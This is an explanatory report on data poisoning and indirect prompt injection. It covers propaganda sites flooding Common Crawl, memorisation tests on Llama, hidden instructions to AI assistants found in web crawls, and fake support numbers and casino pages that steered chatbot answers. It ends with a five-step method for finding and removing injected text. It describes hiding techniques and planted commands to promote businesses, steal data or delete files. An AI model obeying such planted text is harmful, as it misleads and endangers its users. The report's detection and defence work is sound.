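The Pravda network, the best-documented effort to get propaganda into training data, needed no hacking. It is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have published millions of articles. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which examined the network in its April 2026 audit *Pravda in the pipeline*, believes it almost certainly exists to influence language models.

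The researchers compared the list of pages on the network's English-language site with Common Crawl's records. In November 2024, Common Crawl had 37 of the site's articles. A year later it had about 40,000. The site publishes a full list of its pages for crawlers, which makes the site easy to copy.

If filters kept 5.5% of these pages, as they did with the comment pages, about 2,200 would reach a corpus. That is far more than the 250 in the backdoor experiments, but those experiments are a poor guide to the articles' effect because the articles aren't built around a trigger.

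To see whether a model had learned similar material, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hasn't had the later training that produces a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. They couldn't test most Pravda articles this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023. Instead they tried older material from other operations:

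- The model reproduced a January 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
- The model did not reproduce articles from a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
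- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms. Their pages load the text with JavaScript, and the copies in Common Crawl that the researchers checked were empty.
- It did reproduce a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster, as well as phone numbers from other releases that Glassbridge-linked firms had distributed in plain HTML.

The Doppelgänger result shows that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a given model, or may leave no trace that this test can find. The RT article was probably in Llama's training data, but the copy could have come from any site that carried it. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers. Its evidence doesn't establish this, because a model that can complete an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when a user asks a question.

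Common Crawl also contains a little text that is openly intended as poison. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty text and code for AI crawlers, all from the developer's own web address. Other site owners can pass the material on to crawlers that visit them, so a poisoner can also get text onto other people's domains by recruiting volunteers. The researchers checked one such site, and it didn't appear in Common Crawl.

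### Instructions for AI systems that read pages live

Some websites contain hidden instructions for AI assistants, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Google searched monthly Common Crawl snapshots for such text and published the results in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage looked out of place, and finally had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection.

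The genuine instructions were mostly crude. Some told assistants to change their tone, promote a business or stay away from the site. A small number tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this research with a study by the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests some people use shared tools.

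These instructions target an assistant that might follow them while reading the page. During training, a model learns to predict an order to recommend a certain shop as it would any other sentence. A search of Common Crawl can find both kinds of planted text, but an instruction's presence in the archive doesn't mean that its author was trying to influence training.

Advertisers can also influence an assistant through its user. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicks the button, the assistant receives an instruction meant to store a lasting recommendation in its memory. This method doesn't require hacking a site or getting text into the training data.

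### Trusted sites that have steered chatbot answers

*SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, published by the security company ZeroFox in July 2025, describes scammers who put fake customer service numbers on trusted sites. ZeroFox found dozens of PDFs on a University of Michigan file-sharing service, all uploaded within 24 hours, and similar files on the sites of other universities and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. The scammers posted links to the files on public forums and link lists to help search engines find them. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning* reports that Google and its Gemini assistant presented one of the fake numbers as genuine.

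The scammers may not have hacked these sites. ZeroFox advises universities and agencies to require a login or block bots where people can upload files, which suggests at least some upload areas were open to anyone.

Aurascape, another security company, announced in December 2025 what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind, although ZeroFox had described a very similar one five months earlier. Aurascape says some of the planted pages were on "compromised" government and university sites, and others were YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for Emirates' official reservations number, they got the number of a scam call center. They got the same number when they asked about British Airways.

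Even when an assistant gave the right number, it sometimes drew on pages that contained fake ones. The announcement is a press release from a company that sells AI security products, and it doesn't show how much the hacked sites contributed compared with YouTube and Yelp.

Scammers can run the same fraud without a trusted domain. CYJAX, also a security company, found 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines on Cloudflare's free hosting service. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) reports that people lost money after trusting fake support numbers in answers from Google's and OpenAI's systems, but it doesn't mention hacked sites.

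The clearest examples of apparently hacked sites come from James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft. He asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos and checked the pages it cited. One was on the website of a practising lawyer in California who represents victims of domestic violence. Another, on an American summer camp's site, looked blank because its list of casinos was in white text on a white background. ChatGPT also cited casino pages on expired domains. One of these domains had belonged to an arts charity that closed in 2018, and the BBC and CNN still linked to it.

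Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* notes that these were personal tests, not a comprehensive study. Brockbank inferred the hacks from the mismatch between the pages and the sites' owners. He points out that someone may have created the pages to gain links, and ChatGPT may have picked them up by accident.

None of these cases shows an effect on training. ChatGPT cited the casino pages as sources, and all were dated within the previous month, so it almost certainly found them through live search. A search-based answer can also include a fake number without any change to the model, although Bullock writes that scammers are "effectively" training language models.

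Live search is also the more attractive target for most people who want to manipulate chatbots, because they can check the result within days. The text they plant may still end up in training data. Llama has recalled phone numbers from press releases, which suggests that a model could also memorize a fake support number if enough copies survived filtering.

### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

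To work, ordinary spam must appear in search results and lead to the site it promotes, and a fake support number eventually produces a victim who complains. A poisoning payload needs no link or human reader, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

Few people are well placed to notice such a payload. A site owner who finds strange text will probably delete it without asking what it was for. Google's scan searched for phrases typical of instructions, so it would have missed a hidden paragraph that only praised a brand. A large AI company that found poison in its unpublished data might prefer not to announce it.

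Even if someone found a payload, it might be hard to recognize as an attempt to poison training data. A few fluent paragraphs about a casino could be meant to attract search traffic, influence live chatbot answers or shape a future model, and would look much the same in each case. Confirming that they were meant for training would probably require the attacker's own messages, or a trigger that served no other purpose.

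The effect of all this on the odds is easy to work out for assumed numbers. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone had planted a training payload on a hacked site, and a 20% chance that a public report would exist if they had. The chance that it has happened, given that there is no report, is:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

The lack of reported cases lowers the estimate only from 10% to 8%. If researchers regularly searched crawls for such payloads and could detect 90% of them, the same lack of reports would lower it to about 1%.

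## How to find and remove injected text from a crawl

A corpus builder can look for injected spam in five steps, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The steps require Common Crawl's raw HTML, because text extraction discards the styling and link addresses that best identify a hidden block. Every step also catches some legitimate text, so it is usually better to mark suspicious passages at each step and decide what to delete after the last one.

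### Step 1: Strip text that the page hides

Before extraction, a program can delete elements that the page's styling hides. This styling may be in the element's tag, as in the garden-chair example, or in a style section elsewhere in the same HTML. Kaspersky found a casino block whose tag contained only the label "ads-gold". A style section just above it gave everything with that label zero height and transparent text, so a program that checks only the tags would keep the block.

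*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) lists further checks, including font size, clipping, position and colour contrast. Its software runs them on pages loaded in a browser and can only approximate them on stored HTML. This matters more for some hiding methods than for others. The table shows the methods that Khodayari and colleagues found for 2,703 hidden AI instructions, many of which used several. The last column is a judgement based on how each method works.

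| How the page hides the text | Instructions | Can stored HTML reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 | Often, if the HTML gives both colours |
| Another element covers it | 1,860 | Seldom |
| Position outside the visible area | 1,802 | Only if the HTML gives an obvious offset |
| Tiny font | 1,358 | Yes, if the HTML gives the size |
| Box no more than one pixel wide or high | 851 | Yes, if the HTML gives the size |
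| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 | Yes, if the setting is in the HTML |

A rule for the last row alone would catch only about 10% of these instructions, but just over half of the hacked Indonesian pages used `display: none`.

Comparing a page's source text with its visible text takes more computation but works for any hiding method. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that draws the page as an image, reads the visible words with character recognition, and reports words that are in the source but not in the image. The tool found the hidden text in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding it. Its false alarm rate was about 0.092%, but it examines only passages that already resemble instructions to an AI, so checking all text would probably raise more false alarms. It also needs the page's images and style files, which Common Crawl usually lacks. Fetching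 the page again may not help, because the owner may have removed the spam by then.

Deleting all hidden text would also remove legitimate hidden text that Google allows, such as the contents of tabs and text for screen readers. A help page whose answers unfold when a visitor clicks on the questions could lose every answer. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes markers on GitHub that are hidden by design. After filtering, 3.4% of the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments in that study still contained hidden text.

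A safer rule deletes a hidden block only if it also links to other websites. This keeps most accordions and screen-reader labels, but it misses hidden text without links, which someone trying to poison a model might plant. The link attribute `rel="dofollow"`, which Kaspersky found in many spam blocks, is further evidence of spam, because links pass on ranking value by default and legitimate pages rarely need the attribute.

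### Step 2: Flag passages that don't fit the site

Liao and colleagues compared a site's search results for a spam term with its other search results. A corpus builder has the pages themselves, so the same distance formula can compare each passage with the rest of the site. Suppose a university's site and two passages from its river article have these word counts:

| Text | student | course | research | library | online | water | river | casino | slot | bonus |
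|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the site | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden casino block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Paragraph about the river | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The casino block shares only the word "online" with the site, so its distance is:

1 − (4 × 10) / (11.9 × 62.7) ≈ 0.95

The river paragraph's distance is 0.64. With the 0.9 threshold from the 2015 study, the program flags only the casino block. At a university that teaches casino management, "casino" would be common in the site's own counts, and the casino block's distance would be much lower.

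This method can wrongly flag short passages. A legitimate notice about a bread-baking class may have no words in common with the site's usual text, which gives it a distance of 1. The program should therefore flag a passage only if it also contains a term from a list of common spam subjects. It will still flag some gambling research and advice on addiction.

A filter that looks for text unrelated to a site's usual subjects will miss spam that uses the site's own vocabulary. Essay mills, for example, advertise with words such as "student", "course" and "essay", which are also common on university pages. Commercial sites are even harder to filter because their subjects vary so much. When Liao and colleagues tried a preliminary version of their method on .com sites, 9% of the sites it flagged were clean, compared with 1.5% in the main study.

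The comparison also fails if spam makes up most of the site. On Nvidia's subdomain, 62,000 spam articles would have made spam look normal and any remaining event pages look out of place. Using an older crawl as the reference reduces this risk. For a large university, comparing each passage with its own department's site also helps, since a medical school and a law school use different words.

### Step 3: Compare copies of the page across crawls

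Injected spam often appears suddenly and disappears when the owner repairs the page. A program can find it by collecting copies of each page from several crawls, splitting them into passages and recording which copies contain each passage. If a block of casino spam is missing in May, present in June and gone in July, the program flags the June copy. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for reader comments, treating new ones as higher risk.

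This step needs a copy from before the attack and another from after the repair. Suppose Common Crawl includes a page in half of its monthly crawls, at random. The chance of at least one copy in the three crawls before the infected one is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The chance of having both an earlier and a later copy of a page is 87.5% × 87.5%, or about 77%. It will be lower for pages that Common Crawl seldom visits. The newest crawl can't be fully checked until later crawls come out.

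The comparison doesn't depend on styling or subject, so it can catch a visible, fluent paragraph that the first two steps would miss. But it can't catch spam that nobody removes, and neglected sites probably supply a large share of the spam in a crawl. It also doesn't work on new pages created by spammers, because there is nothing to compare them with.

This test would also flag legitimate temporary text, such as event notices, job advertisements, holiday opening hours and lists of recent headlines, so it works best together with another sign of spam. When it finds a hacked page, it also provides a clean copy that can replace the infected one.

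### Step 4: Look for the same text or links on unrelated sites

A casino may buy links on the sites of a law firm, a summer camp and a university library. The owners of these sites have little reason to link to the same casino, so a link that appears on all three is suspicious. Finding such links requires scanning the whole crawl and counting the separate domains on which each link or sentence appears.

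Repeated text should be counted once per site. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one instruction template appeared on 1,463 pages across only two hosts, while another appeared on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. A page count would rank the first template higher, but the second is much better evidence of text spreading between sites.

Exact matching misses small changes in wording, so Khodayari and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation, replaced numbers with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their words. Their 15,387 instructions fell into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the instructions. Another 144 templates appeared only once, so comparing sites would not find them. Spammers can also evade such comparisons by giving each hacked site its own links, as the campaign that used names like "harvardpress" apparently did.

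Many legitimate sentences also appear on thousands of sites, including cookie notices, copyright licences, press releases and famous quotations. An exception list can protect the most common ones from removal. For the rest, the builder can remove repeated text only if it is also hidden or off-topic.

### Step 5: Turn recurring patterns into rules

Once the earlier steps have found a pattern, such as a casino's address or a spammer's standard sentence, a builder can save it as a rule and run it on every new crawl. This takes little computation, even with thousands of rules. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which checks for all the phrases in a single pass through the text.

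The Slovak audit's reusable tests work in much the same way. Šuppa and colleagues also store each rule's evidence and likely false positives, and provide a program that lists the documents to drop, so other users of the corpus can apply the list without repeating the search. Together, the seven rules would remove 6.1% of the documents but 16.3% of the words, so a builder should check both figures before deleting anything.

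Rules become outdated as spammers change tactics. The audit's adult-spam rules matched 0.53% of documents from the older crawls, but only 0.06% of those from the eight newest. A sudden rise in matches doesn't prove an attack, because normal variation in a single crawl can exceed the limits that Šuppa and colleagues set for the whole corpus. Rules also delete legitimate pages that quote the spam, such as news reports and security advice.

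### How false alarms add up

Suppose a crawl has a million pages and 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, contain injected spam. A detector finds all 1,000 but also flags 1.5% of the clean pages. That is 14,985 false alarms, or about fifteen clean pages for every hacked one. The general formula is:

clean pages flagged per hacked page = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

Here p is the share of pages that are hacked, d is the share of hacked pages that the detector finds, and f is the share of clean pages that it flags by mistake.

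In Liao and colleagues' study, 1.5% was the share of flagged sites that turned out to be clean, which is a different measure from the 1.5% in this example. When they tested their method on 300 infected and 300 clean sites, it flagged 0.4% of the clean ones and found 92% of the infected ones. A page detector with the same accuracy would still flag more than four clean pages for every hacked one in this crawl.

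A second test can greatly improve the ratio if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second test also flags 90% of the hacked pages that the first one flagged.

| Tests applied | Hacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Clean pages per hacked page |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 1,000 | 14,985 | 15 |
| Second test repeats 2% of the false alarms | 900 | 300 | 0.33 |
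| Second test repeats 20% of the false alarms | 900 | 2,997 | 3.3 |

A test for hidden links works well with a test for off-topic text, because few legitimate collapsible sections are about casinos and also link to other sites. Pairing two tests that both look for gambling words would work poorly, since a page about gambling addiction could trigger both.

People can also check the passages that a phrase search finds. Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl and found 27,860 passages that matched a phrase, but only 12,075 (43%) were real instructions to AI systems. The reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and position so that one decision could cover many pages.

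The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the results are used. A list that publicly names hacked sites needs to be much more accurate than a filter that only removes text. Losing 1.5% of clean pages hardly shrinks a corpus whose ordinary filters already discard most pages, but the losses would fall heavily on certain subjects, such as sexual health, medicines and gambling research.

### When to cut a passage, a page or a domain

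Blocking whole domains makes each false alarm far more damaging. If the million pages came from 100 universities with 10,000 pages each, a 1.5% false alarm rate would flag about 150 clean pages at every university, and a rule that dropped a domain after one flag would delete the entire crawl.

The right amount to remove depends on how the spam got there:

- **Passage:** If the spam has clear edges and the rest of the page is genuine, cut only the spam. Removing the casino block from the river article deletes 30 words and keeps 1,000. The page's title also needs checking, because attackers often change it.
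- **Page:** If spam makes up most of the text, or is so mixed with the article that its edges are unclear, drop the page or use a clean copy from another crawl.
- **Folder or subdomain:** If spammers added many pages in one place, drop that part of the site. On one site under California's government domain, Liao and colleagues found spam pages in a folder called "play".
- **Domain:** If nothing genuine is left, as when a spammer has bought an expired domain, drop the whole domain, but only from crawls made after the takeover.

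Google's ranking systems can also assess a section of a site independently of the rest, according to *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024).

### What these steps can't find

The five steps work because most spam is repetitive and out of place. They could miss a well-written paragraph, added to a university's nutrition page, claiming that one brand of vitamins works better than the others. The paragraph is visible and suits the page. Comparing crawls would show that it is new, but an honest update would look the same, and the paragraph may never be removed if nobody notices it. If the attacker words the claim differently on every site, searches for repeated sentences will also miss it, and there will be no pattern to turn into a rule.

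A careful reader might also accept the paragraph, as the native speaker accepted most of the possibly hijacked Slovak articles. Rewriting the corpus with a language model removes most backdoor triggers, but in Graf and colleagues' test it preserved about two-thirds of the brand claims. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also found that harmful training data can pass screening.

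An attacker who wants to change a model's opinion probably has to repeat the claim many times, and a search based on meaning might find it even when the wording varies. But a popular product also gets many similar reviews, so a builder would still need evidence that the claims came from the same source. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures do little about a hacked university page, where the planted text appears to be the university's own.

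### What site owners, Common Crawl and search companies can do

Site owners can remove spam at its source, which keeps it out of future crawls. Kaspersky recommends opening a page's source code and searching for CSS that hides text, such as `display: none`, `opacity: 0` and `height: 0`, and for words such as "casino" and "porn". Owners should also check the site's database and its header and footer templates, since one altered template can put spam on every page. A browser's source view won't show spam that the server sends only to search crawlers, but Google Search Console, a free service, lets owners see a page as Google received it.

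To prevent new attacks, owners should keep their site's software up to date, delete unused plug-ins, avoid pirated templates and protect administrator accounts with two-factor authentication. Kaspersky also recommends backing up the site regularly and limiting which files the web server can change. Universities and agencies that accept comments or uploads can require an account, limit how often people post and review unusual submissions. They should also delete DNS records that point to cloud services they no longer rent.

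Researchers and companies that find spam should tell the owners of the affected sites, as Liao and colleagues did for their most prominent cases. A notice that only lists bad pages may not solve the problem, since most of the sites that Stivala and colleagues notified about spam PDFs later served new ones. A useful notice also explains how the spam probably got there and what else to check.

Shared lists of infected pages would save corpus builders from each having to find the same spam. Existing security lists miss many infections. More than 75% of those that Liao and colleagues found were missing from both of the services they checked. A list for corpus builders should give the exact page and the dates when it carried spam, so that builders can remove the infected copy and keep clean ones from other years.

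Common Crawl could publish a list of hacked sites alongside its index without changing the archived pages. Search companies could contribute the most, because their crawlers run scripts and receive cloaked spam that Common Crawl misses. A public list of sites that are still vulnerable would also help attackers, so the publisher should notify owners and give them time to make repairs before listing their sites.
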